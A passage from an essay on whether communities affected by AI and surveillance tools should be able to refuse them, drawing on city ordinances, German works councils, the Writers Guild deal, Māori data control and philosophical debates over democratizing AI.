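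San Francisco's voters instead loosened their city's limits on police surveillance. In 2019 the city had adopted an ordinance based on the ACLU's model, including the country's first municipal ban on face recognition. The police then needed the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, to approve a policy before they could use a new surveillance tool. In March 2024 about 54% of voters approved Proposition E, which then-mayor London Breed had put on the ballot. It lets the police use a new tool for up to a year before submitting a policy, and then continue unless the board votes to stop them. *How SF Went From Restricting Police Surveillance to Expanding It* (Sturm, 2026) places this change in the longer history of intelligence gathering since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

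The ACLU's local branch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed Proposition E, but voters passed it, so critics of technocracy can't easily object that experts imposed it. Defenders of the people whom the police watch most closely might still object that those people can be outnumbered in a citywide vote as easily as in a randomly chosen assembly.

Local votes can also block projects that large companies want. On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. These measures concern buildings, electricity and water, so companies can still sell AI tools to the same towns. But they show that residents can make binding decisions about a technical industry without being experts in it.

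### Works councils in Germany

German employees have one of the strongest legal powers to delay a tool's introduction. In any workplace with at least five permanent employees, staff can elect a works council to represent them. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, the employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this to any technology that could monitor employees, whatever the employer intends, so the rule covers a great deal of ordinary office software.

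Suppose a call centre wants software that scores its agents' tone of voice. If the works council refuses, the employer can't switch the software on, and a court can order it to stop if it tries. Either side can then call in a conciliation board, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair, and the board's decision takes the place of an agreement. The works council can therefore delay the software and obtain conditions, such as a ban on using the scores to dismiss anyone, but it can't always block the software.

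Since 2021, the law has also let a works council that has to assess an AI system bring in a specialist at the employer's expense, and the employer can't dispute the need for one. The specialist advises the elected members, who make the decision. This is close to Arnstein's recommendation that residents be able to hire and fire their own technicians.

A German works council's power to refuse a tool is limited. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg rejected a council's attempt to stop employees from using ChatGPT. The employees used private accounts through a web browser, and the employer couldn't see what they typed, so the council had no monitoring to approve. Most small firms have no works council, and fewer than half of private-sector employees have one. Nobody seems to count refusals nationally. Most disputes probably end in an agreement about how to use the software, which neither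 side has much reason to publicise.

### What Hollywood's writers won

The Writers Guild of America, the union for film and television writers, had no comparable law to rely on, so its members went on strike for 148 days in 2023, over pay and staffing as well as AI. Under the agreement that followed, a studio can't require writers to use AI software and must tell them if any material it gives them came from AI. Text produced by AI doesn't count as "literary material", so a studio can't use it to reduce a writer's credit or pay.

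Under the Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with the studios, each writer can refuse to use AI, and colleagues can still use it if the company consents. The agreement does not stop studios from using AI in other ways. It also leaves open whether studios can train AI on writers' scripts, though the guild reserved its right to object.

These terms bind only the companies that signed, and only until the contract ends. The 2023 agreement expired on 1 May 2026, so the guild had to bargain over AI again, whereas a law usually stays in force until someone repeals it. A union's bargaining position also depends on how much the studios need its members at the time, and better AI could reduce that need.

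### Indigenous control of data

Outsiders have long collected data about Indigenous peoples and published it without their consent. In 1998 First Nations in Canada drew up the OCAP principles of ownership, control, access and possession. Under these principles, a First Nation collectively owns information about its community, controls how others collect and use it, can see it no matter who holds it, and ideally holds it itself. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the CARE principles of collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Neither set is law, but a funder, an ethics committee or a contract can require researchers to follow them.

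The power to refuse depends most on possessing the data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, for example, keeps its Māori language recordings from 2018 on its own equipment and has turned down an American data company that offered to pay for Māori speech. Others can use its data only under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which requires any benefit to return to the Māori people. Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own speech recognition, so it could refuse the company and still have the technology.

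But Te Hiku can only refuse access to data it holds. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. In 2023 Keoni Mahelona and colleagues at Te Hiku pointed out that this included 1,381 hours in Māori, more than four times what the 2018 campaign had collected. OpenAI had not needed to ask Te Hiku. Holding data doesn't let a group refuse a tool if developers can get the same kind of data elsewhere.

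### The Brooklyn tenants

In 2018 the owner of Atlantic Plaza Towers, a pair of Brooklyn apartment buildings with about 700 flats, planned to replace the tenants' electronic keys with face recognition. Most of the tenants were Black. The flats were rent-stabilised, meaning the state limited the rent, so the owner needed permission from the state housing agency to change how people got in. The agency had to notify the tenants, who could then object.

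The tenants organised door to door. After some of them handed out leaflets in the lobby, the managers sent them security-camera pictures of themselves. In May 2019 more than 130 tenants filed a formal objection through Brooklyn Legal Services, which represents people who can't afford a lawyer. Researchers supported them, and findings like those of the *Gender Shades* audit gave them another argument. But the tenants also objected to being tracked at home, and a more accurate system would still have tracked them. In November the landlord dropped the plan.

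The tenants had no power to refuse the system. The state agency could have approved it over their objections, but the landlord withdrew before the agency decided. The permit rule still helped the tenants by giving them notice of the plan and time to organise before anyone installed a camera.

The tenants' lawyers and researchers worked for them on a question the tenants had chosen, as the scientists did in Flint. The tenants also kept speaking for themselves, to reporters and later to legislators. So experts can strengthen a refusal without displacing the people who make it.

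### What made refusal effective?

| Arrangement | Who can refuse | When | Does it bind? | Record of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle's ordinance | City council | Before purchase or use | Yes, but the working group only advises | Council approved police cameras in 2024 and 2025 |
| Oakland's ordinance | City council | Before purchase or use | Yes, but the commission only advises | Council overrode the commission on Flock in 2025 |
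| San Diego's ordinance | City council | Before use, or within four years for older tools | Yes, unless the mayor's veto stands | 54 approvals in 2025, two removals in 2026 |
| Portland's referendum | Voters | Before any known use | Yes | One ban |
| San Francisco after Proposition E | Board of Supervisors | After up to a year of use | Yes | No count available |
| Works councils | Elected employees | Before introduction | Yes, until a conciliation board decides | No national count |
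| Writers Guild agreement | Each writer | When a studio proposes AI | Yes, for studios that signed | No count available |
| Te Hiku Media | The organisation | Before it shares data | Only for data it holds | At least one company turned away |
| Brooklyn tenants | Nobody among the tenants | Before installation | No | One plan withdrawn |

A legal power to refuse was neither sufficient nor always necessary. San Diego's council had the same power in December 2025 as in November 2026, but by the second vote members had heard about possible misuse and faced a full and angry chamber. The Brooklyn tenants won without any such power. Two of the best-known refusals in these cities also came before their current ordinances: the retreat from Oakland's surveillance hub, and the Seattle mayor's 2013 decision to cancel a police drone programme before it began because residents objected. But public pressure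 alone is unreliable, as opponents filled the room in Seattle and Oakland and lost both votes.

Tools were easier to refuse before they were in use. When Portland and the Brooklyn tenants said no, nobody had to remove equipment, retrain staff or explain to the public why a crime had gone unsolved. San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley also banned face recognition pre-emptively. The late refusals in San Diego and Mountain View both followed evidence or suspicion of misuse. It seems that people can stop a tool early by objecting to its purpose, but once it is in use they also need signs of misuse. These cases are few and mostly famous, though, since failed tenants' campaigns rarely make the news.

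Organised groups mattered in nearly every success, and they did best when the other side needed something from them. Studios need scripts, employers need staff, and Te Hiku had recordings that companies would pay for. Welfare claimants have no such leverage, and they can't strike without giving up their income. The works council would be the easiest of these arrangements to adapt for them, because its power comes from a statute rather than from anything its members can withhold.

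The rules also differ in what happens if nobody acts. Under the ACLU's model, a tool stays off until the council approves it, so the police have to win a vote. Proposition E reversed this in San Francisco, where a tool now stays on unless opponents win a vote to stop it. San Diego's four-year grace period did the same for its older tools. Groups with little time and money are better off when delay keeps a tool off, as in Germany, where an employer can't switch on the software while it is still in dispute with the works council.

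## Should affected people have the final say?

Studios and employers sometimes need their staff's agreement before they use a tool, but a city rarely needs its welfare claimants' agreement. The record of past refusals can't settle whether it should, because that is a moral question. Claimants could have three different powers. A *right to be heard* would require the city to listen to them before adopting a fraud score, and to give reasons if it disagreed. A *vote* would give them a share in the decision, though they could lose. A *veto* would let them stop the score even if everyone else wanted it.

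### Three arguments for community authority

Many people think that those who bear the consequences of a decision should share in making it. *The Right to AI* (2025) argues that everyone affected by AI systems is entitled to "shape, critique, and govern" them. But a right to share in a decision doesn't give any one group the final say. Amsterdam's fraud score affected taxpayers and caseworkers as well as welfare recipients. If every resident had an equal vote, welfare recipients would have less than 4% of the total.

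The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in 2010 that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. Amsterdam would have to count each recipient's vote about 26 times to give recipients half the say. Nobody can measure stakes that precisely, though reserved seats apply the idea crudely. The argument from consequences therefore supports a vote, perhaps a heavily weighted one. It supports a veto only when one group bears nearly all the consequences, as a patient does when she decides whether to have an operation.

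Another argument concerns power that people cannot check, which Philip Pettit and other philosophers call domination. They think it is wrong even when the powerful behave well, because a kind dictator's subjects have no guarantee that he will be kind tomorrow. In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) see a milder form of domination in AI projects whose developers invite people to take part but can exclude or ignore them at will. They want the law to require an independent person or body in the design process to suggest whom to include and check what developers do with the advice. Participants could also contest the developers' response. The independent person would need special training in including people, so the proposal partly relies on another expert.

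The argument about unchecked power supports any check that doesn't depend on the goodwill of the people in charge. A veto would meet that condition, and an appeal to a court or a vote to remove the officials responsible might too. If claimants alone had an unlimited veto, other residents would have no check on them.

The third argument is that people know things about their own lives that experts miss. Murphy and Taylor (2023), in *To democratize or not to democratize AI?*, expect communities' local knowledge to make AI more effective and less harmful. The Cumbrian farmers' warnings about sheep are an example from outside AI. Such knowledge is a strong reason to hear people early, while a team can still change its plans, but a weak reason to give them authority. If a good survey could collect the same knowledge, people would not need a vote. And on matters where experts know more, the argument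 favours the experts.

In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (2024), Wielinga and Buijsman look for reasons to democratize AI that do not depend on better results. They cite research on courts and other institutions that finds people care whether someone listened to them and took their needs seriously, even when they lose. In a 2019 experiment by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, groups used an algorithm to divide goods among their members. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make it seem fairer, but letting the groups discuss and change the division did, even though 80% of them left it as it was.

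Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that these groups may have found that the division was already the best available. An agency could also exploit such findings by holding pleasant meetings that change nothing. But Lee's participants could change the outcome, so the experiment is better evidence for giving people some control than for just listening to them.

### Himmelreich's five objections

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He supports democracy but thinks broad, direct participation is the wrong way to extend it to AI.

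Himmelreich's most basic objection is that the call for participation rests on weak grounds. According to Maas and Moreno Inglés, he argues that participation takes a lot of resources and can lead to worse-informed decisions, so it needs a justification. That justification could be coercion, pervasive effects on people's lives, or involvement in a system of cooperation. Himmelreich thinks AI adds none of these by itself. For example, judges could jail defendants long before they had risk scores, so the coercion comes from the court.

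Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that medicine, finance and the courts now depend so much on AI that people can't opt out of it, which is coercion in a broad sense. This argument seems too broad, since people can't really opt out of electricity or accounting either. Wielinga and Buijsman have a better reply. They point out that governments' fraud scores are coercive by Himmelreich's own standard, and cite a 2021 Dutch study showing that municipal civil servants develop such systems without a political decision. Himmelreich could answer that welfare offices needed more democratic control long before they had algorithms. That is true, but the introduction of a new scoring system is a good occasion to add that control.

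Himmelreich also considers wider participation *redundant*, because it overlaps with existing ways of governing. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that laws leave a great deal open. A law requiring watermarks on AI-generated work wouldn't mean the public had agreed to let companies replace translators with AI. Existing government can also fail to work as intended, as when Amsterdam's officials were late to tell the elected council about Smart Check. But the obvious remedy was a council vote, which is closer to Himmelreich's position than giving claimants a veto would be.

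Participation also takes resources, and the people with the most at stake often have the least time, money and influence. Wielinga and Buijsman borrow a comparison from the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus, who likens some requests for marginalised people's help to expecting wheelchair users to become architects so that buildings will be accessible. They would pay participants and involve them mainly in governing AI rather than designing products, because design takes more work and may mostly benefit the product's owner.

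Davies and Tennison (2025), in *The Participatory Turn*, answer the complaint about cost by saying that a tiny fraction of AI development budgets would pay for fast, large-scale public input. In 2023 their organisation, Connected by Data, brought together 11 randomly chosen members of the British public to study AI governance alongside the government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. The panel shows that organisers can work quickly, but it was too small to show what it would cost to give thousands of claimants real power. *The urban right to AI* more usefully proposes matching the amount of participation to the risk and comparing its cost with that of a harmful system; Amsterdam could have held many meetings with the money it spent on Smart Check.

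Himmelreich's fourth objection is that wider participation is *morally myopic*, meaning it creates its own oversights and moral problems. For instance, current claimants on a panel might bargain for an easier appeal procedure and forget people who haven't yet applied. The best reply is that experts overlook people too, as Amsterdam's analysts overlooked full-time parents. The objection is therefore a reason to involve several groups and let none of them decide alone.

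Finally, he argues that participation is the wrong response to injustice. People call for democratic AI after hearing about discriminatory hiring software, but a vote may not stop discrimination, and the majority may not mind it. Wielinga and Buijsman think a process that effectively represented oppressed groups would probably help, though they offer no direct evidence and accept that there may be better remedies. They also argue that having a say matters even if it doesn't improve the result. That is a good reason to hear people out, but an applicant rejected by biased software probably needs legal help more than a chance to participate.

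Himmelreich would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. A welfare office could publish its plans before buying any technology, answer objections in writing and let elected councillors decide whether to use it. Claimants would gain a good deal from this, but the office and councillors could still reject every objection they made.

### Cases that strain every answer

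Imagine that 70% of a city's voters approve police face recognition, and the police use it mostly in one immigrant district. Wielinga and Buijsman warn that majority voting may fail minorities, and want decision-makers to guarantee oppressed groups representation and give them due weight. But the district's representatives could speak first, receive a careful answer and still lose. A veto would protect the district better, although some residents may be crime victims who want the cameras. A legal right against discriminatory surveillance would protect each resident without requiring the district to agree.

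A veto can also preserve a worse human process, as Amsterdam's return to its biased caseworkers shows. Suppose caseworkers needlessly investigate 60 of every 1,000 applicants, and good tests suggest that a score would reduce this to 40. If a claimants' council vetoes the score, 20 more people in every 1,000 will face a needless investigation. The council may still have good reasons for a veto. It may be easier to argue with a caseworker than with a score, and a city with a cheap tool may start using it on more people. But the council should have to weigh these reasons against the harm to those 20 people.

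One solution would be a temporary veto that let the claimants' council block the score for a year. During that year, the city would have to test its caseworkers by the same measures as the software and publish both results. The elected council would then decide in public whether to use the score. The software would stay off in the meantime, as under Germany's works council rules, but claimants could not protect a bad process indefinitely.

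Any veto needs a list of the people who hold it. Employees are on a payroll, so a works council knows who its voters are. Nobody keeps such a list for the people affected by a fraud score, who could include claimants' children and people too frightened to apply. Political theorists call the question of who should get a vote the boundary problem. Asking who is affected does not fully solve it, because the answer can depend on the decision. Current claimants are affected if the city scores everyone, but not if it scores only new applicants.

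Some theorists would include only people who are subject to a decision's force, not everyone it affects. This considerably narrower group would include a person whose payments the city can stop, but not a taxpayer with an opinion about fraud. It would also exclude people who never applied because they feared the score. The case for a veto weakens as it becomes less clear who should be included. A right to be heard avoids most of this difficulty, since a city can accept evidence from anyone without first deciding who belongs.

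A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, affects so many people that "affected community" hardly identifies a particular group. Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, reviewed the ten projects that OpenAI funded and interviewed some of the teams. They found a shared assumption that participation must work on a large scale, concern a single model and produce abstract principles that people agree on. They encourage other forms of participation, perhaps ones that technology companies don't run.

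The parents at one school could decide whether teachers may use a chatbot to mark essays. They know the school, they can see the results, and their refusal would not bind anyone else's children. But if one community could veto the release of a model that makes cyberattacks easier, it would be deciding for the rest of the world. National legislatures and agreements between governments are imperfect ways to make such decisions, but they have some claim to act for millions of people who will never attend a meeting.

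Lay people also get some technical facts wrong. Software can still discriminate by nationality after developers delete nationality from the data, because other details can reveal it, but many people expect the deletion to solve the problem. *The urban right to AI* proposes that residents set the objectives, the limits and the acceptable risks, and leave technical settings to experts. This works for the choice of programming language, but less well for the score above which Smart Check sent an application to investigators. That threshold looked like a technical setting, but it determined how many people the city would investigate. Experts would have to tell residents which settings have such effects.

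A patient can refuse an operation because of a mistaken belief, but she can't make a surgeon perform one that doesn't work. Similarly, claimants might be entitled to reject a score even if they misunderstand it, but the city need not adopt a repair that tests show to be useless. The comparison weakens when a refusal mainly harms other people. If a patients' group rejected a good system for matching kidneys because of a factual mistake, people on the waiting list could die. In that case, correcting the mistake should matter more than respecting the refusal.

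### Where courts, rights and elected bodies fit better

Even supporters of participation such as Birhane and colleagues would leave some decisions to democratic institutions and laws. The case is clearest for basic rights, which exist partly so that people don't have to win a vote to keep them.

The Dutch government had a system called SyRI, which combined records from several agencies to find people who might be committing fraud, and had used it in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil rights groups, a trade union and two writers sued. In February 2020, the district court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, because the system was not transparent enough for anyone to check properly. Parliament had approved that law, so an elected body had failed to protect the people concerned.

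The judges did not decide whether scoring poor people was a good idea, and they accepted that governments may use new technology against fraud. Courts are good at deciding whether a government has gone beyond what the law allows and at correcting a mistake in one person's case, but they are poorly placed to decide whether a lawful tool is worth its cost or whether the money should go to caseworkers instead. Lawsuits are also slow, and the people who bring them need lawyers, so this route depends on experts too.

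Elected councils are better suited to decisions that set one group's interests against another's, because they can weigh a fraud score against other uses of the money and voters can remove them. Their main weakness is that claimants are a small share of voters. For a coercive tool such as a fraud score, the most defensible arrangement seems to be one in which anyone has a right to be heard, the people it would score have a temporary veto, and the elected council takes the final vote in public, with courts enforcing rights against all of them. This would not give affected people the final say, but it would prevent officials from ignoring them.

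### The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit

Experts who give up the final decision can still keep control indirectly, for example by writing the questions, choosing the vocabulary or deciding whose complaints count as evidence. Any proposal for a more modest role for experts has to address this objection.

One practical attempt came from Seattle. Katell, Dailey and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists*, describe materials to help people without technical training question their governments about software. The toolkit has three parts:

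- **A flowchart** helps users work out whether a government technology is a surveillance tool or an automated decision system, and what it does.
- **A list of questions** covers a system's social setting, how it could fail technically, and how it could discriminate even when it works correctly.
- **An interactive demonstration** shows how face recognition works, including how the way developers train a model can lead to harm.

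If a licence-plate camera misreads a plate and the police stop the wrong driver, it has failed technically. Worshippers may have more to fear from a camera that works as designed and correctly records everyone who parks outside their mosque.

The researchers first planned to write for government employees who wanted to find bias in their own systems. Their main partner, a civil rights organisation, encouraged them to write for community organisers instead. Two groups from its coalition also took part. The team made a new prototype every week, held design sessions with its partners, and ran panels with people who had experienced the harms in question. It also met regularly with five members of a data science lab.

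Among these advisers, the data scientists preferred full descriptions with correct terms such as "clustering" and "classification", while the organisers found that language overwhelming. The team kept revising the text to make it readable and keep it accurate. It also tried to describe what each system does, instead of taking the common shortcut of asking whether a machine can "see".

Officials needed help too, because lay people were not alone in getting technical facts wrong. In earlier research, the team found that the city employees who carried out Seattle's surveillance ordinance did not regard any of their technologies as algorithmic, although several used machine learning. The employees thought about data collection and privacy, and so missed other risks.

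The team drew three lessons in a later paper, *Toward Situated Interventions for Algorithmic Equity* (Katell and colleagues, 2020). Many of the most useful remedies were not technical. Community groups got more from materials about their own city than from general ones. Describing a harm as algorithmic bias suggested that better data would fix it, which could hide the question of whether to use the technology at all. The researchers had reached the critics' main conclusion through their work with organisers.

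The toolkit keeps experts partly in charge, because researchers wrote the flowchart and the questions, and a group that relies on them may overlook a harm that nobody listed. But partners changed whom the toolkit was for, and organisers can use it without its makers present and reach conclusions the makers would reject. Katell and colleagues ask whether even perfectly accurate face recognition belongs in a democratic society. However, the toolkit does not give anyone a vote, and the approval of Seattle's police cameras shows that asking good questions is sometimes not enough.

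### Humble technical practices

Widder's (2024) interviews suggest that technologists take numbers more seriously than lived experience. He would let researchers keep counting, but proposes "humble technical practices" that make clear the limits of what can be learned from them. Most papers already list possible flaws in their data or methods. Widder asks researchers to also say what measurement itself leaves out, and then direct readers to people with other kinds of knowledge. He thinks this may be especially effective in a talk on a prominent platform.

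An auditor of a city's fraud score might ordinarily write that the score wrongly flags 4% of men and 4% of women, and that the sample was small. A humbler auditor would add that the audit did not measure what an investigation does to a family, and that equal error rates can't show whether the city should score anyone. The first page of the report could include a statement that claimants wrote and the auditor could not edit. The auditor could also refuse to call the score "approved".

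An admission of limits can easily become a courtesy that requires no sacrifice from the expert. It may even make her more persuasive, since people tend to trust someone who admits gaps. Officials can also quote the 4% and leave out the rest. Widder partly anticipates this by asking those with more power to share it, and by supporting audits led by advocates and activists. He also notes that people harmed by AI often receive no pay for describing their experience, while academics may be paid to collect those accounts. An auditor who writes a paragraph about her limitations gives nothing up unless claimants also get money, space or control that she would otherwise have had.

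### Designs that the public can criticise

Glen Weyl is an economist and the founder of RadicalxChange, a movement for new economic and political institutions. In *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (2019), he criticises the technocratic culture that he says shaped him. He defines technocracy as leaving most policy to people trained in formal methods, while the public judges only the final results. He finds this outlook in economics and in parts of the technology world, including work on AI alignment.

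Weyl's argument begins with the fact that every formal model has to leave things out. Experts tend to miss the omissions that don't affect people like themselves. If outsiders can object only after seeing the results, a disaster has to happen before anyone corrects the model. He therefore wants experts to explain their designs simply enough that people outside the profession can criticise them, combine them with other ideas and put them to new uses. He considers this explanation part of the design work, not publicity that comes afterwards.

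Some American school districts use methods from economics to match pupils to schools. Weyl complains that these methods apply principles of justice meant for a whole society within a single district. In his view, this makes the matching look fair while shutting down arguments about desegregation, busing and taxes. A bias test on a fraud score can narrow a debate in the same way.

Weyl's historical evidence is less convincing. He lists failures such as Brazil's planned capital, Brasília, and the Soviet famine in Ukraine. He treats the famine as an accident of planning, although historians still dispute whether it was deliberate. He mentions a few great successes but doesn't compare experts' record with that of politicians or voters. The argument about blind spots holds without the catastrophes, because Amsterdam's missing data on parents is a small example of the same problem.

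A city that followed Weyl's advice might replace a complicated score with a one-page list of points. Claimants could see that a second registered address adds three points, and object that separated parents often have one. Someone else might instead use the list to find people who are missing out on benefits, much as de Zwart suggested in Amsterdam. But experts would still have written the first version, and a simple design can make a bad idea more persuasive. Weyl's proposal overcomes the charge of gentler control only if the public sees the design before the city commits to it and someone outside the profession can reject it.

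### Four uses for computing

In *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020), Rediet Abebe and colleagues describe four roles in which technical work can help when the underlying problem is social. One of them, "synecdoche", is named after the figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole.

| Role | What technical work contributes | How it could keep experts in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Measures a problem, as *Gender Shades* did | Researchers choose what to measure |
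| Formaliser | Makes officials state exactly what a rule is for | Aims that are hard to specify may drop out |
| Rebuttal | Shows that software can't do what its promoters promise | Objections that aren't technical may seem less serious |
| Synecdoche | Uses a dispute about software to draw attention to an older injustice | The software may get all the attention |

None of these roles requires an expert to decide whether a system is used. A formaliser, for example, could ask a city whether its fraud score is meant to save money, prevent debt or punish dishonesty. Each aim calls for a different score, or perhaps none. Once officials have to put an aim in writing, claimants can challenge it. The danger is that the formaliser then treats the officials' written aim as settled.

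Experts stay most clearly within their technical authority when they rebut claims about what technology can do. In 2017 the US immigration agency ICE wanted software to predict which visitors would contribute to society and which might commit crimes or acts of terrorism. Fifty-four computer scientists and other experts wrote that no computational method could reliably assess such traits. Civil rights organisations also opposed the plan in a letter of their own. The following year ICE dropped the predictive software and planned to pay people to do the monitoring instead. The experts had been right about the software, but whether anyone should monitor visitors in this way was not a technical question, and ICE could continue the monitoring without an algorithm.
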